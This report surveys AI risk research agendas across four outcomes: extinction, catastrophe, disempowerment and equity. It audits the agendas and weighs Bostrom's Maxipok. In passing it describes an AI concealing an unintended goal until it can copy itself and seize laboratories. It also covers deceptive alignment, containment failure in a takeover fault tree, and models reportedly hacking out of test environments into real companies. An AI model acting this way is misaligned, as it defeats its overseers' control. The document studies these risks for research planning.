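# Designing an AI Risk Research Agenda that Covers Extinction, Global Catastrophe, Human Disempowerment and Equity

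## The four outcomes and the dispute over which to study

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from human extinction to hiring programs that mark applicants down for their surnames. Money and researchers are limited, so anyone planning this research has to choose which outcomes to study, and people in the field disagree about the choice. Some programmes concentrate on extinction. Others also study global catastrophes that people survive, human disempowerment (the loss of human control over society), and AI equity (how fairly AI's harms and benefits are distributed).

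### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

Extinction is the death of every human being. In one much-discussed route to extinction, AI makes a lethal virus so cheap to design that somebody builds one, and it kills everyone. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that the virus does the killing in this scenario and AI only makes the virus more likely. In another route, the AI system itself acts against people. Richard Seymour, who rejects the idea, summarises it in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026): training leaves a system with a goal its designers never intended, the system conceals the goal until it can act on it, and then it copies itself onto other machines and takes control of biological laboratories or weapons.

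A global catastrophe is an event that seriously damages human civilisation worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Studies that quantify it use different thresholds, so a probability of "catastrophe" means little unless the threshold is stated. An incident in spring 2026 suggests how AI could help cause one. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026), drawing on a CNN report, describes how an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to write up the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's text wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces mobilised to board the ship, and planes had taken off before officials examined the report and called off the operation. The catastrophe would have been a war between two nuclear powers. It is hard to judge how close this came,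 since the claim that AI "almost started a war" rests on one CNN source, but the chatbot's error was an ordinary one that did not require a very capable system.

The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt over a few centuries. A dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make its own overthrow impossible could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people. The dictatorship is an example of what researchers call lock-in, in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time.

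Human disempowerment is the loss of humanity's meaningful influence over its own future. It can happen suddenly, through a takeover by AI systems, or gradually, and everyone may survive it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the gradual version in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because neither the economy nor the state can run without human work. Payment for labour has made up around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, economies and states no longer depend on human work, and people's votes, strikes and purchases have less influence. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented, and a strike by workers whom nobody needs has no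 force. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that do not, and the winners can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion in their favour.

Disempowerment could be mild to live through. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and perhaps gain some, but have less say in economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. It is doubtful that people would resist as little as such scenarios suppose. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts of gradual disempowerment, argues that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress, and describes one in which people hand over their decisions to AI systems and never challenge those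 systems.

Plenty of automation leaves people in charge, so disempowerment needs a stricter test before it counts as existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places effective human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), where influence means the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of that influence together with the permanent loss of any realistic means of regaining it. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research plan from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for philosophy and economics, lists disempowerment as a catastrophe where it makes the future substantially worse than continued human control would have made it. If AI systems permanently took over and governed better than people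 did, the outcome would therefore be permanent disempowerment under the first test but not a catastrophe under the second.

Disempowerment can also refer to individuals rather than humanity as a whole. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines whether single conversations with AI assistants distort users' picture of reality, or draw them into value judgements and actions that are not authentically their own. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, and a chatbot nudges them towards putting economic needs above the environment, or the reverse. Many such conversations might in time weaken a society's control over its own direction. But counting them measures effects on users, and humanity could lose control of its institutions even if hardly any users were misled.

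The outcomes overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some cases twice. Extinction is also a global catastrophe and an existential one, and it ends human agency. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 12 per cent chance that humanity permanently loses its agency, by extinction or otherwise. The chance of at least one of the two is then 12 per cent, not 17, and the chance of disempowerment with survivors is 7 per cent.

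### Three senses of AI equity

AI equity can mean fair treatment by AI systems, a fair distribution of AI's benefits, harms and risks, or a fair say in decisions about AI. Any of these can easily exist without the others.

Fair treatment concerns how a system handles each person it deals with. The hiring program that marks applicants down for their surnames treats them unfairly. One cause is the text such systems learn from. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru describes even Wikipedia as heavily biased and overwhelmingly Western and male.

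The data centres that train and run AI models illustrate the other two senses. A model's owners and users may live anywhere, while the people near the buildings put up with the land use and, they fear, higher electricity prices. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 77 per cent of respondents worried about rising electricity rates. That complaint is about shares. The other sense, say, concerns whether residents can stop a project, and some could. By one tally, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026.

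A company could compensate all its neighbours generously without asking their permission, so they would get a fair share but have no say in the decision. A face-recognition system could treat people alike by identifying all faces equally well, yet police could still use it in only one district. Research that tests models for bias therefore covers only one part of equity, and not clearly the largest.

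Equity compares people with one another, while disempowerment concerns humanity as a whole. A dictatorship that AI keeps in power falls between the two. It is the extreme case of an unfair say, since a few people keep their influence and everyone else loses it. Unequal shares can also become entrenched. The Global Priorities Institute raises the possibility that lock-in preserves a world of high inequality, low privacy and low freedom for a very long time. Whether permanent inequality is a drastic enough loss to count as existential depends on how bad one thinks inequality is, which a definition cannot settle.

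### Risk, and what a research agenda decides

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. To use invented figures, a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a billion people comes to ten million expected deaths. A 0.1 per cent chance of extinction, with about eight billion people alive, comes to eight million. The survivable disaster is the larger risk by this count, but extinction becomes the larger one if the count includes people who would otherwise have been born later.

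Benthall breaks the product down further, into *R = H × E × V*. *H* is the probability of the hazard, *E* is the value of what is exposed to it, and *V* is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. In the case of the virus, *H* is the chance that somebody makes and releases it, *E* is at most all future human life, and *V* is the degree to which the virus would destroy that life if released. AI raises *H* by making the virus easier to design. Vaccines and public health services lower *V*, which is why Benthall thinks that people who fear this outcome should press for better epidemiology as well as for rules on AI. The formula is only a convenience, because it needs a common unit for *E* and there is no agreed way to measure a loss of political influence or an unfair share of electricity costs in lives.

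A research agenda sets out which questions a group will pursue. It also determines, openly or by default, the group's methods, spending and hiring. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda has a typical structure, moving from broad topics, such as catastrophic risk from AI, to strands of work and then to questions. One strand is threat modelling, which means carefully working out how a particular harm might come about and how large it would be. The institute invites research arguing that a risk is not real on the same terms as research arguing that it is. Another strand, on political philosophy, includes the question of whether AI will entrench inequalities of wealth and power. In practice, choosing which outcomes to study also means choosing colleagues, since modelling the threat of rogue AI requires decision theorists and computer scientists, while the question about inequality requires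 economists and political theorists.

Much of the research on these outcomes comes from two communities. AI safety formed around controlling capable systems and the severe risks they might pose in future. One of its central problems is alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people want. AI ethics formed around fairness, accountability and present harms. Gebru is among its best-known figures. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when, according to Democracy Now!, the company fired her over a paper on large language models' financial cost, environmental impact and tendency to promote racism. She then founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The two communities have worked largely separately, though some people belong to both.

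### The dispute in autumn 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after about three years of research into training AI, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a social media post, he accused both firms of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time senior staff who were staying agreed in public, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems.

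Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes", and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The figures are less comparable than they look, because Hubinger was talking about everybody dying within ten years, while the survey's wording included disasters that people might survive. Marks used a similar phrase, "(or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall asked in exasperation what could be similarly bad. Permanent disempowerment is one possible answer, though people who use the phrase do not necessarily mean that.

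Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. US senators on the left and right responded. Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg doubts that the argument had improved since earlier warnings, and notes that a claim can spread because it is already spreading, whether or not it is true. He thinks the post spread partly because American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March. If he is right, anger about electricity bills and local control helped a warning about extinction to spread, though nobody has tested the link.

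The replies came quickly and raised different objections. Some critics think the extinction claim is wrong or badly inflated. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about the scenario and added that a fixation on the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. Seymour argues in Jacobin that a language model is a fixed mathematical function, and that its "goals" are regularities observers read into its output and cannot cause it to form plans of its own. Marks had pointed to models that hacked out of secure test environments and into real companies without anyone asking them to. Such incidents do damage however one describes the models, but they don't come close to showing that a system would set out to kill everyone.

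Other critics focus more on whom the claim serves than on whether it is true. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, sets aside what the executives believe and calls talk of existential risk a convenient way to avoid known harms. In an interview with Goodman (2026) and Nermeen Shaikh, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru describes a process of regulatory capture in which companies present their products as superintelligent, then lobby for the right to police themselves, and so escape liability under existing law. There is separate evidence on whether attention to extinction draws effort away from present harms.

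Marcetic takes a third position in Jacobin, arguing that flawed systems already kill people, though he does not tell readers to stop worrying about superintelligence. He attributes the deaths of scores of Iranian schoolgirls partly to US officers who trusted a targeting tool to catch errors it missed. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is likewise more afraid of people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. Leigh Phillips answers the sceptics on the left in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI threatens many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes human extinction.

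A research planner who agrees with Marcus about the probability of extinction has a reason to spend less on studying it. One who agrees only with Lennard might keep the research and change how the institute talks about it, and one persuaded by Marcetic would add work on military and medical errors without, in principle, dropping anything. The case for concentrating on extinction does not depend on Hubinger's 10 per cent figure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Under that rule, preventing extinction could still come first if its probability were much lower. But existential catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment, so the rule does not single out extinction.

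## What published research agendas include and leave out

Two institutes can both say they study the risks of AI and share almost no research questions. The difference is easiest to see in the body of their published agendas, because institutes can list many dangers in an introduction without committing to study them.

### Auditing an agenda strand by strand

A simple audit of an agenda starts with the scope statement, because topics excluded there are unlikely to come back later. The auditor then lists the strands, meaning the smallest units of research with their own heading or label, and notes which of the four outcomes each one addresses: extinction, survivable global catastrophe, disempowerment or equity.

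An outcome counts as a focus if a strand or group of strands exists mainly to study it. It counts as a mention if it appears only as an example, a list item, or one question in a strand about something else. The distinction matters because institutes hire people for strands and publish papers under them, but nobody has to work on an outcome just because it is listed. Some strands will fit none of the four outcomes and need their own column.

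The Global Priorities Institute, which closed in 2025, wrote its AI agenda when AI was a new area for it and expected the document to grow. The agenda cites work up to 2023 and lists 14 strands of research. Seven come under catastrophic risk: threat modelling, models of how advanced AI will behave, what AI should be aligned with, deceptive alignment (a system pretending to have the goals its designers want), strategies for reducing risk, political philosophy, and comparisons with other causes. Four come under the trajectory of civilisation: lock-in, rapid change, shaping the future, and the pace of AI development. The other three concern digital minds, meaning AI systems that might themselves deserve moral consideration. This count leaves out the three bullet points that open each of two topics, because they describe possible outcomes rather than research.

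The institute's agenda focuses on both extinction and disempowerment. Its first topic opens by naming three catastrophes (extinction, disempowerment and AI-enabled dictatorship), and the seven strands follow from them. No strand has extinction in its title because the institute sorted them by type of work. Catastrophes that humanity survives get less attention, though the introduction refers to vast numbers of deaths and the political philosophy strand includes a question about war between great powers.

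Besides the question about inequality in the political philosophy strand and the example of an unequal world under lock-in, the agenda touches on equity twice without using the word. Under rapid change, the institute suggests that powerful actors might agree in advance to share AI's benefits, which concerns fair shares. Under shaping the future, it asks what role democratic processes should play in decisions about using AI, which concerns a fair say. A generous count might include the strand on what AI should be aligned with, since it covers the problem of people whose preferences conflict. The agenda does not mention fair treatment by AI systems. Equity comes up in three or four of the 14 strands but is the focus of none, and the three strands on digital minds fall outside the four topics of this report.

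Dictatorship is hard to classify because it could count as human disempowerment or as an unfair say in decisions, which is an equity problem. An auditor who classified it under equity would also have to count equity as a focus of the agenda, which would change the audit's conclusion. The method has no rule for choosing between the two, so it helps if auditors publish the rule they used and have a second person code the document independently.

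### Agendas built around catastrophe

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sets out a research agenda on human extinction. At the time, Critch and Krueger knew of no other technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They chose extinction partly because it is concrete and most people agree that it matters. Their 29 research directions range from simple relationships between people and AI to complicated ones. Twelve concern one person, or one group acting as one, and a single AI system. Eight concern one person and several systems, five concern several people and one system, and four concern several of each.

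Critch and Krueger required each research direction to have some potential use in protecting humanity from extinction. They kept directions that researchers would pursue anyway for unrelated reasons. They also kept ones that might do harm, since removing those would have left "a very empty document". As a result, a direction's title is a poor guide to the outcome it is meant to address. Transparency, preference learning (working out what people want) and ways for several people to share control of a system could all appear in an agenda on fairness. An auditor therefore has to code the stated purpose of each direction.

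ARCHES includes equity and disempowerment mostly as possible causes of extinction. Critch and Krueger list the economic displacement of people and "human enfeeblement" among the social conditions that make a disaster more likely. They treat fairness and accountability as present-day problems that could become matters of existential safety once AI systems have much more influence. A researcher following the agenda would study economic displacement to find out whether it makes extinction more likely. If it did not, the agenda would give no reason to continue, even if millions of people had lost their livelihoods. "As a cause" is therefore worth recording as a separate category from "focus" and "mention".

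Critch and Krueger state openly that they neglect many social issues and safety problems below the existential scale, and that the omission is not a judgement of how important these are. This is more useful than a token paragraph on inequality would have been, because readers then know they must look elsewhere for these topics.

Critch and Krueger also attach a note to every research direction on its possible side effects. They modeled the notes on a 2018 proposal by the ACM Future of Computing Academy, a group of computer scientists, that peer reviewers should require authors to discuss the harm their work might do as well as the good. The notes describe what might happen if people use a technique carelessly or too early, and Critch and Krueger stress that they are not forecasts. Such notes let a narrow agenda acknowledge other outcomes with little effort. But a harm that appears only in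 a note is merely mentioned, since nobody has the job of studying it.

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute think tank in 2011, assess AI alongside climate change, biodiversity loss, nuclear war, bioterrorism, pandemics and asteroids in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2018). They ask what the risks are, how big they are, what actions would reduce them and by how much. They focus partly on survivable catastrophes, which ARCHES sets aside, and distinguish among extinction, permanent collapse and collapse followed by recovery. They explicitly leave out futures worse than extinction, in which total human welfare is negative.

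Their treatment of AI is much narrower than their treatment of catastrophe. The main scenario is a takeover by artificial superintelligence, which they analyze with a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must all hold for a disaster to happen. The system can become able to take over only if superintelligence is physically possible, somebody builds an early AI that starts to improve itself, and containment fails. The takeover ends in catastrophe only if people fail to give the system safe goals, the system doesn't adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. They also consider the misuse of a superintelligence that people have contained. The tree leaves out gradual disempowerment, because every path runs through a single system that becomes powerful enough to seize control.

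Equity is missing from the assessment, and the reason lies in the mathematics. Baum and Barrett evaluate an action *a* by its expected value. If welfare counts equally wherever and whenever it occurs, as they assume, their formula reduces to

*EV(a) = Σ P(c) × U(c)*

where *P(c)* is the probability of a possible consequence *c*, and *U(c)* is the total welfare in that consequence across all places and times. Suppose ten people have 5 units of welfare each in one future, while in another five people have 9 units and five have 1. Both futures total 50, so the formula ranks them equally. Since it adds up welfare and not money, it does register that a hundred pounds helps a poor person more than a rich one. But it is indifferent to who ends up with the welfare, and that is much of what people who care about equity object to.

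A second formula omits the distinction between extinction and recovery, which the prose includes. To compare actions under a limited budget, Baum and Barrett multiply the reduction in the probability of global catastrophe by the severity of a catastrophe, then divide by the action's cost. They use the same figure for severity throughout, so it cancels out of any comparison. They acknowledge this and say that a complete analysis would correct it. An auditor should therefore check the measure that researchers use to rank their options, as well as the outcomes they describe.

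### Documents written by consensus

A committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) for an international conference, and more than 100 participants then commented on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updated it in July 2026, with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers. Each version has 13 numbered sections, which work reasonably well as research strands. Both cover only technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, and exclude research on policy. That exclusion alone leaves out much of equity, because who should share in AI's profits or have a veto over a data centre is largely a policy question.

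Both versions have a section on loss of control. The contributors define it as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it, and they include cases where people hand over control passively. Because this definition comes close to disempowerment, disempowerment counts as a focus. In 2026 the contributors also named gradual disempowerment, citing Kulveit and colleagues twice. They recommend studying how it develops and how people could keep meaningful control of their institutions.

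The word "extinction" appears in the 2025 version in a quotation from a public statement signed by AI researchers and chief executives, but it does not appear in the main 2026 report. Both versions still call for research on biological weapons and on systems that undermine human control, which are two of the routes by which AI might cause extinction. The 2026 contributors warn that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. An audit that records only named outcomes will undercount this kind of work, so it helps to record the hazards too.

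Both versions include inequality in the same list of nine topics that field tests might examine. The 2026 contributors go somewhat further. They say that current research greatly under-emphasises AI's effects on society, and that studies of those effects should take account of the estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI. In the section on specifying how AI should behave, they warn against "pluralism washing", where technical work on reflecting diverse views distracts from biases and imbalances of power. They also concede that better technical tools do little to distribute AI's benefits fairly. However, no section is specifically about equity.

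A keyword search would have scored equity too high. The 2026 contributors want institutions that ensure "distributional AI safety", which in context means keeping large populations of interacting AI agents safe, although the phrase sounds like a concern with fair shares.

The 2026 version also shows that a research agenda can cover present harms without covering equity, including who bears more of those harms. Besides the 13 sections, it groups research priorities into seven policy areas, among them child safety and mental health. The contributors report that in one year 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes. Yet none of the seven areas is about discrimination or the distribution of AI's benefits.

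Omissions from a consensus document are hard to interpret. Such a document is meant to record points of broad agreement, so a topic may be missing because the contributors thought it unimportant or because they could not agree on it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI rather than proposing research. The countries that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, and the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. Counting strands does not suit a review of evidence, but the report's scope shows what it leaves out. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes a focus on general-purpose systems and "emerging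 risks". The focus on general-purpose systems excludes a face-recognition system built for one job, however unfairly it works. The focus on emerging risks probably also reduces coverage of older, unsolved problems such as biased hiring software.

For the agendas with units to count, the audit comes out as follows.

| Agenda | Extinction | Survivable global catastrophe | Disempowerment | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
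| Global Priorities Institute, 14 strands | Focus | Mention | Focus | Mention |
| Critch and Krueger, 29 directions | Focus | Mention | As a cause | As a cause |
| Baum and Barrett, 4 categories of risk | Focus | Focus | As a cause | None |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 13 sections | Mention | Mention | Focus | Mention |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 13 sections | None | Mention | Focus | Mention |

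Equity is the only outcome that none of the five documents focuses on. But all five come from people who work on safety or catastrophic risk, and a sample of agendas from AI ethics would presumably look very different.

### A deliberate narrowing in the UK

Most agendas don't announce what they leave out, but the British government did. When it set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, as The Independent reported. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

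Kyle gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to a parliamentary committee (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that it matched what the public expected of such a body, and that others were already dealing with bias and freedom of speech. Fortune (2025) reported a further motive, that the change would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start.

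The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that technology experts feared the government was moving away from safety and towards national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, was among those who said they were deeply concerned. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more troubled by the British institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It argued that using advanced AI models for national security is itself risky because the models are vulnerable to cyber-attack.

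The British institute did not narrow its work to extinction, since it kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms to individuals. It dropped fair treatment by AI systems, or at least its commitment to study it. Kyle's point about other bodies is reasonable in principle, since no single organisation has to cover all four outcomes, and an audit of one agenda cannot show a gap in a whole country's research. Whether it holds here depends on whether those other bodies have the expertise and access to test advanced models for bias.

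Kyle maintained that the institute's work "won't change". If he and Hogarth were right, the institute had done little on bias even while bias was in its remit, and Sunak's description had made it sound broader than it was. Otherwise, the institute stopped some work. Comparing the two remits cannot show which happened.

### Money and output

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has been unusually frank about the gap between its research agenda and its funding. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, describes the integrated assessment as GCRI's flagship project in a talk notice, *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*. The assessment was meant to guide work comparing risks with one another, which *GCRI 2019 Plans* calls the "conceptual heart" of the organisation. The same document states that this work had never received any significant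 funding. Funders nearly always supported research on particular risks, and many asked for research on AI.

AI was the largest of the seven topics in the institute's 2019 plans, because funders wanted work on it and the institute saw good opportunities there. An audit of the plans would miss this and give each topic equal weight. The aftermath of catastrophe was not a major focus, although the institute thought it crucial for deciding whether to concentrate on extinction and knew of few other groups working on it. An outcome can therefore have its own strand in an agenda for years while very little work is done on it. Budgets, staff lists and grant records would show how much work each strand receives, but published agendas seldom include them.

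An institute's publications can also depart from its plans. In 2019 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described its work on AI ethics, meaning the choice of values to program into AI systems, as somewhat tangential, and did not expect it to become a significant focus. A later page from the institute lists ten papers on AI, five of them about ethics. Four of those argue for, or examine, concern for nonhumans, the environment or sustainability. The fifth considers how people might rig AI systems that take their values from society as a whole, much as governments rig elections by suppressing votes or spreading disinformation. That paper bears directly on whether people get a fair say, which the integrated assessment left out. Only one of the ten is mainly about an AI takeover. The number of papers is a rough measure of effort, however, because at least two of the ethics papers are short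 and the takeover paper may have taken longer than both.

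## Whether preventing extinction should come before everything else

The philosophical case for putting extinction prevention first comes largely from Nick Bostrom, and it began with a question about how fast technology should advance. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other stars. The local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives with every second of delay, and far more if minds can run on computers. Someone who wants to maximize the number of good lives might conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible.

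Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who want to maximise total welfare should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of settling space sooner. He reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years and people today could bring settlement forward by decades at most, while a catastrophe that prevented settlement would lose all of that time. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1 per cent of a billion years is 10 million.

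You can accept this without being a utilitarian, but you have to think that good lives add up and count much the same whenever people live them. The case is weaker if morality mainly concerns people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom estimated that, on that view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss in the same range as the harm from world poverty, hunger and disease. The case becomes overwhelming again if some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy a settled universe. Speed then matters too, because they could die of old age if caution delays settlement.

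Bostrom later turned this conclusion into Maxipok, whose name is short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome.

The 2003 argument compares making the future safer with making it start sooner, but not with making it better. Starting a century sooner adds one century to billions of years, but making every later century 1 per cent better would be worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. Much of the dispute over Maxipok is about whether anyone can make such a lasting improvement.

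### Futures worth almost nothing or almost everything

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that lowering existential risk is not the only good way to improve the very long-term future. They accept longtermism, the view that effects on that future matter most. They say lowering existential risk would be the only good way to improve it if a premise they call Dichotomy were true.

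Dichotomy is the view that possible futures fall into two tight clusters, one of little or no value and one of very high value, whatever anyone does now. Suppose the best realistic future is worth 100 and nearly all futures are worth either less than 1 or between 95 and 100. Moving from 0 to 96 gains far more than moving from 96 to 97, so only the odds of landing in the upper cluster are worth working on. Bostrom had similarly said that the idea of existential risk is most useful where likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and less useful where they vary by degrees.

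To show what is at stake, MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts:

*ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)*

Here *x* is the action and *b* is the baseline of wasting the time or money instead. *Px* and *Pb* are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe in each case, and *Kx* and *Kb* are the expected values of the future if it is avoided. *ΔEV* is the expected value gained by choosing *x* over *b*, counting a future after existential catastrophe as worth zero. The first term, *(Px − Pb)Kb*, is the action's existential impact, the part of its value that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second, *Px(Kx − Kb)*, is its trajectory impact, the part that comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe occurs.

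Their test case is a world in which small terrorist groups can make biological weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian rule and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. The probability of survival is 0.99 without the world government (*Pb*) and 1 with it (*Px*). If a surviving future is worth 100 without the world government (*Kb*), it is worth 95 with it (*Kx*). The existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = +1, the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, and the net effect is −4. Under Maxipok, governments should create the world government anyway, because only the existential impact counts.

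The figures are invented, and different ones would change the verdict. If the initial risk were above 5 per cent, the world government would be worth having. If it destroyed 95 per cent of the future's value rather than 5, it would itself be an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok would also count against it. The example therefore works only for losses that are permanent but moderate, and Dichotomy implies that such losses hardly ever happen.

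### Three defences of Dichotomy

One reason to put preventing extinction first is that decent societies might keep improving until they are close to the best possible. Bostrom suggested this, and MacAskill and Assadi compare it to a planet's gravity, which pulls in objects that come near enough while those further out drift away. If so, a civilisation good enough to reach 1 per cent of possible value might be on course for 90 per cent.

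The argument also has an economic version. Suppose that people care about both their own comfort and doing good, and that extra comfort satisfies them less and less as they get richer, while doing more good stays just as satisfying. Future people may be extremely rich, and if so, they would spend nearly all their extra wealth on doing good, even if they cared about it only slightly.

MacAskill and Assadi's main counterexample is an immortal dictator with all the power in the world, who could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded. The economic version has gaps too. Some selfish wants don't fade with wealth, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to own more than everyone else. And people who sincerely want to do good can be wrong about what it is, and spend the galaxy's resources on temples to their god. A defender could answer that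 people who want to do whatever is right, and who share their evidence, should come to agree over time. But that would apply only to people who want to find out what is right, and they could still agree on something false. I don't think these objections make convergence unlikely, but Dichotomy requires it to be close to certain.

The second defence is that goodness has a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi write the value of an outcome as

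*V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)*

where each *v* is one individual's lifetime wellbeing and *f* is a function that always rises but levels off below some maximum. If the maximum is low, most futures with survivors come close to it. The idea has some intuitive support. Imagine a hundred billion people living happily and freely, with war and environmental destruction over. Hardly anyone would swap that for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction, however good the better thing was.

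However, the ceiling is hard to set. If it is too high, many futures fall well short of it, and if it is too low, the world is already near it and survival adds little. A ceiling also makes today's decisions depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, since their wellbeing goes into the same sum. If that background total is huge, any change people can make now covers a tiny, nearly straight stretch of the curve, so in practice the ceiling makes little difference.

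Suffering is a bigger problem for this defence. Having ten times as many people in agony does seem about ten times as bad, even though having ten times as many in bliss may not seem ten times as good. If there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad, bad futures vary widely in value instead of clustering near zero. MacAskill and Assadi count roughly 10²² reachable star systems. If one solar system's worth of happiness nearly reaches the limit, even a tiny chance that someone fills all the reachable systems with suffering would make human survival bad in expectation. Baum and Barrett leave futures worse than extinction out of their assessment, but anyone who relies on this defence has to account for them.

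According to the third defence, the best use of resources is enormously better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call the best thing one could make "valorium", whatever it turns out to be, and require that other likely uses produce on average less than a thousandth as much value. A civilisation would then have a superb future if it made valorium, and close to nothing by comparison if it made anything else.

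There is little evidence, and it comes from human experience. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people perceive light, sound and weight roughly on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount of sensation, and pleasure may work the same way. Neither finding is much evidence about beings that did not evolve, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

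They reply instead that different groups may divide up the universe. If valorium makers control 30 per cent of it, the future has about 30 per cent of its possible value, and their share could be anything from none to all. This reply is strongest if there are few groups. With thousands of them, the total value might end up near an average that nobody could change much, and surviving until the universe is divided would matter most.

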